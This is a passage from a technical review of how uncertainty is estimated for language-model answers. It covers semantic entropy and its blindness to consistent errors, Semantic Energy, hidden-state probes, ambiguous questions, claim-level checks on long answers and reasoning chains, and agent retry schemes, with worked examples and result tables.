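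Any score computed from these probabilities alone is the same for both questions. Sampling more answers doesn't help, because it only improves the estimates of the same three probabilities.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, turn this example into a theorem. They define epistemic uncertainty as the distance between the model's distribution over meanings, $p$, and the true distribution of answers, $p^*$:

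$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_y p^*(y)\,\ln\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}.$$

For the fire triangle, the true distribution is estimated from how often each answer appears with the subject in text. This gives 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen, and the distance is 0.004. For the capital, Canberra has a true probability of 1, and the distance is 1.10.

They prove that the same problem exists for every possible $p$. If the true distribution equals $p$, the distance is zero. But with $K$ possible answers, $p$ gives at least one a probability of $1/K$ or less, and if that one is the only right answer, the distance is at least $\ln K$. The model's distribution is $p$ in both cases, so no function of it can distinguish the two cases.

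For questions with one right answer, Tomov and colleagues show that a model's consistency is linked to its correctness. With three possible answers, an entropy of at least 1.0 nats means that no answer has a probability above 0.55. That includes the right answer, so the model is wrong at least 45% of the time. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) concludes that most current methods measure a model's internal consistency and don't detect whether its answers are true, which is too strong for these questions.

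Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee. If the entropy is below 0.20, the top answer has a probability of at least 0.95. If that answer is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.05, so its negative log-probability is at least 3.0. A model whose negative log-probability for the right answer averages 0.3 across questions can therefore make such errors on at most 10% of them. This limit depends on the model's overall performance, and the samples for a single question don't show whether the model has made such an error.

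### How common consistent errors are

Farquhar stated the limit in *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, the University of Oxford's announcement of the 2024 paper: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." He added that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless argued that confabulations, which are errors that vary from sample to sample, were a principal kind of error. In their tests, semantic entropy outperformed a classifier trained on hidden states, even though such a classifier can in principle detect consistent errors too. This evidence is indirect, because the classifier may have been weak.

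*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem more directly by checking how often models were wrong when all their sampled answers to a question had the same meaning. Qwen3-8B was wrong on 44% of these questions in a Chinese factual set and 25% in TriviaQA. For ERNIE-21B-A3B, a Baidu model, the figures were 23% and 14%.

The share of consistent answers that are wrong can be higher on hard exams. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people on a graduate computer science course drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI models. One test was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. High agreement raised the chance of a right answer only from 48% over all cases to 52%. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave consistent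 answers less often, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of its high-agreement cases.

The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with recorded versions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than the smaller model's did, but were no more accurate. Shuffling the options showed that some of the agreement came from the exam format, because models partly favoured certain positions. Free-form answers have no options to shuffle, so the 48% figure shouldn't be applied to them.

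Larger models don't seem to make fewer consistent errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as consistent only if 15 sampled answers and the greedy answer all had the same wrong meaning. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. As model size increased, inconsistent errors fell sharply but consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so consistent errors made up a growing share of all errors.

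Reasoning has a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a chain of reasoning, so the weights were identical in both conditions. The measure was the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is the number that give wrong answer $a$. If six wrong answers split 4-1-1, $C$ is 12/30, or 0.4, and if all six match, it is 1.

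When a model was wrong, reasoning made its samples more likely to agree. The probability of agreement rose in all ten comparisons of model size and question set, by a median of 0.13. For the 8-billion-parameter model on competition maths, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The increase also appeared when Althoubi kept only questions that the model often got wrong both with and without reasoning, so it isn't only because the questions that reasoning leaves unsolved are harder. Reasoning also made errors much rarer, reducing the share of questions where fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14% on average.

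Some high-certainty errors concern facts the model can state correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) chose questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then put a short unrelated passage before them. In one passage, a child asked for help with a school project. Another described two students taking a test and contained deliberate spelling mistakes. For two Mistral models, 10% to 40% of the resulting errors were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, whether certainty was measured by token probability or semantic entropy.

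These prompts were designed to cause mistakes, so the percentages don't estimate how often such errors occur in ordinary use. But they show that a model can answer consistently and be wrong only because of how the question was worded. Paraphrasing the question, as Cox and colleagues did, could expose these errors, but it couldn't expose a misconception that the model repeats under every wording.

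### Using more than the sampled answers

To detect consistent errors, a system needs information that the answers themselves don't contain. Tan and colleagues compared several sources of such information. They built one test set in which every wrong answer was a consistent error and another in which every wrong answer was inconsistent. These are the average AUROCs over four models and two question sets:

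| Method | Consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The same, plus a second model's hidden states | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from how Tan and colleagues chose the errors. The samples for each error were unanimous, so its entropy was near zero, while some right answers had higher entropy, which pushes the AUROC below 0.5. The more informative result is that every other method also did worse on consistent errors, including the probes, which they trained on one question set and tested on the other.

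The last row uses a second language model to read the first model's answer. The second model's hidden states help because different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Some of the gain may come from the second model's greater knowledge, since in one test the best setting with a 72-billion-parameter reader ignored the original 7-billion-parameter model. But even 3-billion-parameter readers gave a small improvement.

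### Semantic Energy

Ma and colleagues instead use the model's logits, the raw scores it computes for each token before turning them into probabilities. This conversion, called softmax, discards the logits' overall level. For two candidate tokens, logits of 10 and 5 give probabilities of about 0.993 and 0.007, and so do logits of 20 and 15. Ma and colleagues argue that the lost level is useful because logits tend to be higher for material that resembles the training data.

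They borrow the idea of energy from physics, where a lower-energy state is more stable, and set a token's energy to minus its logit. The method samples $n$ answers and clusters them by meaning, as semantic entropy does. It then gives each answer in cluster $C_k$ the score

$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in C_k}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} -z_{i,t},$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$ and $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of its token at position $t$. Lower values mean less uncertainty. If the average logit is 20, a cluster with six of ten answers scores −12 and one with three scores −6, so a larger cluster counts as more certain. If all ten answers agree, the score is −20, but it would be −15 for another unanimous question with an average logit of 15. Semantic entropy is zero for both.

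These are the AUROCs, first for all questions and then for those where every sampled answer had the same meaning:

| Model and question set | Semantic entropy, all | Semantic Energy, all | Semantic entropy, unanimous | Semantic Energy, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese questions | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.500 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese questions | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.500 | 0.589 |
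| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.500 | 0.658 |

Semantic Energy beat chance on unanimous answers in all four cases, but with an average score of 0.63, it still misses many errors. Semantic entropy was the only established method in the comparison. Sequence probability can also differ between two sets of unanimous answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain requires raw logits.

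The theory also has a gap. Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss, so training doesn't directly fix the overall level of the logits, which the method relies on. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits behave like energies only because of indirect constraints, such as how the network is initialised and regularised. The method needs access to the logits themselves, because the log-probabilities that some commercial services return don't preserve that level.

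### What hidden states add

A model computes its token probabilities from its hidden states, so the hidden states contain at least as much information. The researchers at University College London whose formula for total uncertainty appeared earlier, Liang and colleagues, tested how much of the extra information helps to predict whether an answer is right. They trained probes on features from three levels: the meanings of the greedy answer and 20 samples, the token probabilities of the greedy answer, and the hidden states. Each probe also received the features from the levels before it. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

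| Features | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled meanings | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| Plus token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Plus hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |

PopQA is a set of factual questions with open-ended answers. The improvement was very small on MMLU, where each answer is a single letter. The improvement was also smaller for the other two models. On TriviaQA, adding both kinds of feature raised the AUROC from 0.884 to 0.897 for the Qwen model without instruction tuning, and from 0.882 to 0.899 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

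Liang and colleagues gradually removed answers with low token probabilities, leaving mostly confident ones. Every probe became worse at finding the remaining errors, but on open-ended questions the gaps between probes widened, and hidden states helped most on confident errors, where sampling is weakest.

All these probes learned from answers labelled right or wrong. The score of 0.871 belongs to the probe that used only sampled meanings, not to semantic entropy itself, which needs no labels and did no better. The probe that scored 0.908 used both hidden states and the 20 samples. The experiment therefore supports adding hidden states to samples when labels are available, but gives little evidence on whether either can replace the other. The semantic entropy probes described earlier don't offer the same benefit because, like semantic entropy, they miss errors that the model makes consistently.

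### Questions with more than one valid answer

Ambiguity covers two cases. Some questions are clear but have more than one right answer, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." Others lack essential information, such as "When did the war end?", which doesn't specify the war. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested 16 uncertainty scores on both kinds of question. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions, all checked by people: one with a single right answer, one that accepted any of several answers, and one with essential information removed.

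The five models included GPT-4.1 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The table shows averages on the same scale as the CoCoA results, from 0 for a random order to 1 for a perfect one:

| Score | Single right answer | Several valid answers | Single-answer and unclear questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Degree | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 |
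| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| CoCoA | 0.596 | 0.422 | 0.447 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 scores did worse under both kinds of ambiguity, but for opposite reasons. When a question has several valid answers, right answers get higher uncertainty scores. If a model divides its probability evenly among $N$ valid answers, each has a negative log-probability of $\ln N$, though all are right. Goloburda and colleagues built their questions from the dataset in *MAQA* (2024). As they describe its results, the probability of the top answer falls as the number of valid answers grows, while the total for all valid answers stays about the same. That total would be a better measure of confidence, but computing it requires a list of the valid answers.

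Unclear questions tend to lower the scores instead. The models almost never asked for clarification, and often answered one interpretation consistently, without the spread in answers that should reveal the ambiguity. Goloburda and colleagues counted every direct answer to an unclear question as wrong, so the last column partly measures whether a score can detect unclear questions rather than false answers.

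Tomov and colleagues report a larger decline, to near-random performance, on questions with several valid answers. The difference may come partly from their target, which is how far the model's distribution of answers is from the true one. By that measure, a model that always names oxygen as a component of the fire triangle has infinite epistemic uncertainty because it gives no probability to heat or fuel, even though its answer is always correct. Correctness is the more relevant test for a user who needs one valid answer, and on that test the scores lost accuracy but remained useful.

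Unclear questions also fit badly into the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The standard definition treats uncertainty from the question as irreducible, but a user can remove it by clarifying, for example, which war they meant. Kirchhof and colleagues showed that common definitions of the two kinds contradict each other, and they propose describing uncertainty by where it arises in a conversation. In Liang and colleagues' summary of the proposal, one part comes from what the user left unsaid, the model can reduce uncertainty by asking follow-up questions, and the rest belongs to its reply. This is useful in practice because it shows when a system should ask the user a question instead of searching for a fact.

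### Clarifying the question

Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, separate the causes by changing the question. A language model writes several clarified versions, and the target model answers each one. The part of the uncertainty that comes from ambiguity is the mutual information between the answer $Y$ and the clarification $C$:

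$$I(Y; C \mid x) = H(Y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[H(Y \mid x, c)\big].$$

The first term is the entropy of the answers pooled across all clarified versions of the question. The second is the average entropy of the answers to a single clarified version.

Suppose the answers to "When did the war end?" split evenly between 1918 and 1945, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. After clarification, the model always answers 1918 for the First World War and 1945 for the Second World War, so the second term is 0 and all the entropy comes from ambiguity. Now suppose the model splits evenly between two dates for a clearly specified but obscure battle. The entropy is again 0.69 nats, but clarifying the question doesn't change the answers, so the second term is also 0.69 and the ambiguity is 0.

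In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) object that the answers still depend on what the model has learned. A model that has learned only one of the two dates might give it for both wars, which hides the ambiguity. A model might also answer two equivalent clarifications differently, which creates ambiguity where there is none. They therefore skip the answers, cluster the clarifications by meaning and compute the entropy over those clusters.

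This method averaged an AUROC of 0.633 across three tests of ambiguity detection, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used answers. It also generated 4 to 26 times fewer tokens. Neither AUROC is high enough to identify unclear questions reliably. Clarification also can't help with the fire triangle question, which is already clear.

The text of the sampled answers may reveal what is unclear about a question, which their distribution does not show. If one answer mentions the First World War and another the Second, this suggests that the question leaves the war unclear. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tests a system that attributes a model's uncertainty to an ambiguous question, missing knowledge or both. When the researchers clarified the questions the system had labelled ambiguous, the average uncertainty of an 8-billion-parameter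 Llama model fell from 1.87 to 1.18, a larger drop than for the other labels. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that information about ambiguity helps predict errors from uncertainty scores, though its method needs training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear.

### Repeating an answer in the prompt

Iterative prompting, which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2024, can also handle clear questions with several valid answers. The software samples an answer, adds it to the prompt as one possible answer, and asks the question again. If the model has learned the valid answers, the addition should have little effect on its answers. If it hasn't, it is more likely to copy the answer in the prompt.

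Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often, and we sample a pair in this way:

| | A then A | A then B | B then A | B then B | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first answer has no effect | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The model usually copies it | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The mutual information measures how much the second answer depends on the first. The method assumes that in the true distribution $p^*$ the two answers are independent. If $q$ is the model's distribution over pairs, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the distributions of the first and second answers, then

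$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^*) = I(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q_1 \,\|\, p^*_1) + \mathrm{KL}(q_2 \,\|\, p^*_2) \;\ge\; I(q).$$

The last two distances can't be negative, so the mutual information is a lower bound on how far the model is from the truth. In the second row, that distance is at least 0.37 nats, whatever the right answers are. A single distribution of answers can't support such a conclusion, because it could itself be the true distribution.

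The result depends on the independence assumption. If "fuel" is already in the prompt, the model may answer "oxygen" instead of repeating it, which raises the mutual information even though both answers are right. The bound also gives no information when the mutual information is zero, so a model that always answers "Sydney", whatever the prompt contains, gets the same score as one that always answers "Canberra".

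## Long answers, reasoning chains and agents

Semantic entropy works best for answers that make one claim, and a biography makes dozens. Two accurate biographies of the same person can mention different facts, so neither entails the other and an equivalence judge puts them in separate clusters. Suppose a model has learned 20 facts about someone, and each biography it writes includes five of them, chosen at random. The chance that two biographies include the same five is about 1 in 15,500. Ten sampled biographies will almost certainly form ten clusters and get the maximum entropy of 2.30, even if every sentence is true. A single score for the whole biography also doesn't show which sentences to distrust.

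Farquhar and colleagues point out that when a model resamples one sentence of a long answer, given the text before it, the new sentence often changes the subject, describing family in one sample and profession in the next. The variation then reflects the order in which the model presents facts more than its doubt about them. Researchers therefore split a long answer into sentences or claims and look for evidence about each one.

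### Checking each sentence against fresh samples

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, sampled 20 more answers to the same prompt and measured how well they supported each sentence of the original. They tried five ways of comparing a sentence with the samples:

- **BERTScore** finds the most similar sentence in each sample, using word embeddings.
- **Question answering** turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions, and checks whether a reading model picks the same options from the sample as from the original answer.
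- **Unigram** counts words across all the texts and scores the sentence by its rarest word.
- **NLI** uses the probability that the sample contradicts the sentence, leaving out the neutral label.
- **Prompt** asks a language model whether the sample supports the sentence, and counts "no" as 1 and "yes" as 0.

The test used 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences and found that 27% were accurate. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve. For random scores, this area equals the share of sentences in the class. The last column gives the correlation with human ratings of whole passages.

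| Score | False sentences | True sentences | Whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's average token log-probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 44.2 | 0.58 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 48.1 | 0.61 |
| Unigram | 85.6 | 58.5 | 0.65 |
| NLI | 92.5 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
| Prompt | 93.4 | 67.1 | 0.78 |

The prompt version did best, and the NLI version came close with much less computation. With four samples, the prompt version reached a correlation of 0.76, nearly as good as with 20. Manakul and colleagues then replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. This hardly changed the detection of false sentences (93.6), but raised the correlation for whole passages to 0.86.

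This method can score a true fact as probably false if most samples leave it out. If only three of 20 biographies mention a true but minor fact, a careful judge will answer "no" 17 times and the sentence will score 0.85. The NLI version has a different weakness, because its score depends on the ratio between the probabilities of entailment and contradiction, which are both small when a sample doesn't mention the fact. Sentences are also a coarse unit, since one sentence can combine a correct birthplace with a wrong date.

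### Turning claims into questions

Farquhar and colleagues apply semantic entropy to individual claims. Suppose a model writes that Ross, a little-known scientist, trained as a chemist in Glasgow. (The example is invented.) The method has four steps:

1. A language model splits the biography into claims, one of which is "Ross trained as a chemist in Glasgow".
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim could answer, such as "Where did Ross train?"
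3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. Its prompt includes the biography up to that point.
4. The software computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers plus the original claim, and averages it over the questions.

Here are possible results for three of the questions:

| Question | Original and new answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Where did Ross train? | Glasgow; Glasgow, Glasgow, Edinburgh | 0.56 |
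| What did Ross train as? | Chemist; physicist, chemist, engineer | 1.04 |
| In which country did Ross train? | Scotland; Scotland, Scotland, Scotland | 0 |

The average is 0.53. Errors can enter at every step. A claim may lose its meaning when it is split from its paragraph, although Farquhar and colleagues agreed with all the splits in their data. They name the questions as the main source of error, because some miss the point of the claim. Averaging makes this worse. If only one of six questions tests the false detail and the other five get unanimous answers, the claim's score can't exceed 0.23, even if all four answers to that one question differ. The judge can also group or separate answers wrongly, as it can for short questions.

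Researchers tested semantic entropy on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. They labelled 45 of the 150 claims in the biographies false by hand. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than two alternatives. One asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The other, a version of P(True), showed GPT-4 the resampled answers, asked ten times whether the original answer was true, and used the share of "yes" replies.

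P(True) narrowly overtook semantic entropy in accuracy once the system had rejected the most suspicious 20% of claims. This removed 30 claims, so at least 15 false ones remained among the other 120. P(True) was therefore slightly better at sorting the remaining claims, although semantic entropy was better at finding the worst ones. With so few false claims, one or two of them could account for the narrow lead.

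### Linking claims to the samples that support them

Another approach counts how many sampled biographies support each claim, without using questions. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, extend this count to a graph. They split several sampled answers into claims and merge the duplicates. They then ask a language model whether each answer entails each claim, and link the two if it does.

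The number of links from a claim is its degree, which is the same as counting supporting answers. Closeness centrality also uses the rest of the graph. In a connected graph with $|V|$ points, the closeness of claim $c$ is

$$\frac{|V| - 1}{\sum_{u} d(c,u)},$$

where $d(c,u)$ is the number of links on the shortest path from $c$ to point $u$. A small example with three biographies and four claims shows the difference:

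| Claim | Biographies that support it | Share of biographies | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Leith | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Trained in Glasgow | 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Taught at Aberdeen | 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Won a national prize | 3 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Each of the last two claims appears in only one biography, so counting can't separate them. Closeness ranks the teaching post higher because its biography shares more claims with the others. Jiang and colleagues found that false claims tended to lie further from other claims. But closeness would also rank a false detail higher if it appeared in an otherwise typical biography.

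They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on FActScore, a set of biographies that researchers check against Wikipedia. With ten answers per person, AUROCs were 0.829 to 0.852 for counting and 0.855 to 0.898 for closeness. Some of closeness's gain may come from breaking ties, since ten answers allow only eleven different counts. Adding the model's stated confidence to the count also breaks ties, and it raised GPT-3.5's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.879, more than half of the gain from closeness.

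A later comparison supports this explanation. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, replaced the yes-or-no links in the simple count with entailment probabilities, which seldom tie. They tested five models from the Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 4 families, with ten samples per prompt. These are average AUROCs for detecting false claims, using the best version of each method for each model:

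| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Average entailment by the samples | 0.768 | 0.687 |
| Claim graph | 0.773 | 0.685 |
| Questions about each claim | 0.635 | 0.572 |

The graph had almost no advantage, although it requires splitting every sample into claims and making about three times as many comparisons. A biography with 25 claims needs roughly 750 comparisons instead of 250.

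Turning claims into questions did much worse, and Bouchard and colleagues use the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" to explain why. If the question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", "comedian" and "writer" are also right, so the answers vary even though the claim is true. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this but gives away the answer. Farquhar and colleagues used larger claims and asked six questions about each instead of one, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. They suggest that the method depends heavily on how a system splits the text.

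A system can also use these scores to edit an answer by deleting doubtful claims and having a language model rewrite the rest. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, removing the lower-scoring half of the claims raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%, but it also removed much correct information. Of every 100 claims, the filter removed about 23 false ones and 27 true ones, leaving about 45 of the original 72 true claims.

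### When every sample tells the same false story

When a model writes a biography, each sentence depends on the ones before it. If the model gives someone the wrong profession, it tends to invent a career to match. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) show an example in which several sampled biographies agreed on such a career. When they asked the model about the person's profession in a separate session, its answers varied.

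Their method therefore asks questions about each claim without showing the model the biography. This differs from the method of Farquhar and colleagues, whose prompt includes the earlier text and can carry an earlier mistake into the new answers. A language model then estimates what share of the answers contradict the claim or anything before it. The faithfulness of claim $c$ is one minus that share, averaged over its questions $Q_c$:

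$$F(c) = 1 - \frac{1}{|Q_c|}\sum_{q \in Q_c} X_q,$$

where $X_q$ is the share of contradictory answers to question $q$. If the model says outside the biography that Ross trained as a physicist, a chemist and an engineer, two of the three answers contradict the claim and its faithfulness on that question is 0.33. The method also penalises later claims, by an amount that shrinks with distance, because they may build on the mistake.

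The final score combines faithfulness with the number of samples that support the claim. The published formula defines uncertainty as the support multiplied by the penalty, so a claim with no support would have an uncertainty of zero. The experiments presumably used a corrected form.

Fan and colleagues tested six models with five samples per prompt. On biographies, the method's average AUROC was 0.864, compared with 0.841 for closeness and 0.833 for counting. On LongFact, a set of questions about better-known topics, it was 0.740, compared with 0.714 for closeness and 0.723 for counting. Most of the gain over counting came from the faithfulness score, and the penalty on later claims added less than 0.01. For GPT-4o's biographies, the method did no better than closeness.

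The questions seem more useful for correcting the count than as a score of their own. Questions alone did badly in the comparison by Bouchard and colleagues, even though the best version there usually tested whether the answers contradicted each other. Fan and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.705 on biographies when they used only the token entropy of the short answers, well below the AUROC of simple counting.

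This method takes a lot of computation. To check 485 long answers, GPT-4o wrote 20,387 questions and 61,161 short answers, or about 126 short answers for each long one. The method used about 47% more tokens than the claim-graph method.

### Agreement among reasoning chains

A model that reasons before answering also produces a long text, but the text usually ends in a single checkable answer. A system can compare either the final answers or the reasoning across sampled responses. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) includes both approaches as baselines, measuring the entropy of the final answers and the spread in meaning among five full solutions.

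Comparing reasoning steps and comparing final answers can give different results. In the earlier bike-trip problem, two correct solutions subtracted the distances in a different order and both reached 25 miles. Comparing the full texts would count this difference as uncertainty. Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026), in *SelfCheck-Eval*, also note the opposite case, where two solutions share nearly every step and diverge only at the end. Comparing final answers makes more sense when deciding whether to trust the final answer. Comparing steps is useful when the reasoning itself matters, for instance when a later task will reuse an intermediate result.

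Muhammed and colleagues tested text-based consistency checks on 998 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, with five GPT-4o solutions to each. The checks worked well on biographies but did poorly at identifying correct mathematics solutions, even after special training. Only 137 of the solutions they labelled were fully correct. When a model usually fails, a correct solution may well disagree with the other four samples, so a consistency check will flag it as suspect.

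Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared vote share with a confidence figure that the model states alongside its answer. They used three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and 17 tasks, most of them multiple-choice. When there were several samples, they averaged the stated confidence over those that gave the majority answer. The combined score is the plain average of the two measures. These are the average AUROCs:

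| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Vote share | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Vote share | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining vote share with stated confidence over two samples beat using either measure alone over eight. Using fewer samples saves computation, because each one needs its own chain of reasoning, which in these tests could run to 60,000 tokens. Two samples leave most questions tied on vote share, and the stated confidence breaks those ties.

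With eight samples, vote share scored higher than stated confidence on AIME problems (0.900 against 0.817, though on only 60 problems) and on law (0.668 against 0.594). But Del and colleagues found that, with the same token budget, one model's vote share was a much weaker signal after long reasoning than after short reasoning. This may be because, as Althoubi found, reasoning makes wrong answers more likely to match. Even where vote share ranks answers better, it remains poorly calibrated after reasoning.

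### Agents that retry when answers disagree

Each step in an agent's task can depend on the one before. If the agent identifies the wrong person in the first step, it may answer every later question about that person consistently, just as a model that gets someone's profession wrong may invent a career to match. One approach is to check intermediate answers and retry those that look uncertain.

*Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen, 2026) tested this with a manager model that divides a question among worker models. After each worker answers, the system samples four more answers and computes discrete semantic entropy and a score the paper calls semantic density. This score is the average similarity between the answers' embeddings, so it resembles the degree score more than the earlier measure called semantic density.

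The manager accepts an answer if the density is at least 0.8 and the entropy is at most 1.1. Otherwise it usually rewords the request, tries another worker or consults several at once, up to a limit. The entropy threshold is lenient. Five answers that split 2-2-1 have an entropy of 1.05, so they meet it even though no answer has a majority.

The table compares accuracy with and without the scores:

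| Test | Without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench (refusing harmful requests) | 25% | 61% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 19% | 41% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions with hidden steps) | 70% | 78% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 47% | 55% |
| MuSR (long deductions) | 73% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro Law | 56% | 55% |
| GSM8K (elementary maths) | 96% | 93% |
| MuSiQue (questions that combine facts) | 55% | 45% |
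| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 68% | 54% |

On MuSiQue and HotpotQA, retrying corrected few errors and changed many right answers to wrong ones. The improvement on TruthfulQA is surprising because sampling should miss misconceptions that the model repeats. Knowlton and colleagues report that workers often gave vague or hedged answers on TruthfulQA, and that several misconceptions remained after every retry. The gain may therefore come largely from making vague answers more definite.

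It is also unclear how much of the improvement depends on the uncertainty scores. On StrategyQA, using both scores worked best, but using either alone was worse than using neither. Most configurations ran only once, so chance could explain part of this pattern. None of the three follow-up experiments included a version that retried equally often at random, which would have shown whether the scores were useful for deciding when to retry.

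One question was whether Judith Sheindlin, the television judge, and the founder of the University of Pittsburgh were much alike. The founder, Hugh Henry Brackenridge, was also a judge, but a worker wrongly named the financier Andrew Mellon as the founder. With entropy alone, the score was 1.01 and the manager accepted the mistake. With density alone, the first answer scored 0.65 and triggered a retry, but the worker repeated the error, scored 0.803 and passed. With both scores, several more rounds and a specialist worker led to the right answer.

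Retries can also waste effort. The workers were asked whether someone called Daniel LeFever indirectly caused Kurt Cobain's death. They answered "No" from the start, but the manager went through six rounds before accepting it. When GPT-5.4 did the same job, its first answer had an entropy of 0.05 and was accepted immediately.

Stronger worker models give answers with lower entropy, which leaves the system less to detect. On StrategyQA, average answer entropy was 0.058 for GPT-5.4 and 0.949 for the small local models, yet the system was right 78% of the time with either (one caption gives 75%). An average of 0.058 means that at most about 5% of GPT-5.4's worker answers can have exceeded the entropy threshold, while 22% of the final answers were wrong.

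## How the estimators are tested and how the tests can mislead

Researchers test an uncertainty score by checking how well it predicts errors. In the standard experiment, a model answers several hundred questions that have reference answers, and researchers compute an uncertainty score for each. A correctness judge then compares each answer with the reference and labels it right or wrong. A metric such as AUROC measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, so the result depends on the labels and the metric as well as on the score. Farquhar and colleagues used 400 test questions from each dataset and left out the supporting passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them.

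### Measuring the benefit of refusing to answer

A user may want to know how much a system's accuracy improves if it refuses the questions it is least certain about. Rejection accuracy at X% is the model's accuracy on the X% of questions with the lowest uncertainty. Averaging this over all values of X gives the area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC), which Lin and colleagues used for their graph scores.

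The earlier AUROC example had three right answers with uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and two wrong ones with scores of 0.4 and 0.9. If the system refuses the most uncertain answers first, the accuracies are:

| Answers kept | Using the scores | Perfect order | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 75% | 75% | 60% |
| 3 | 67% | 100% | 60% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
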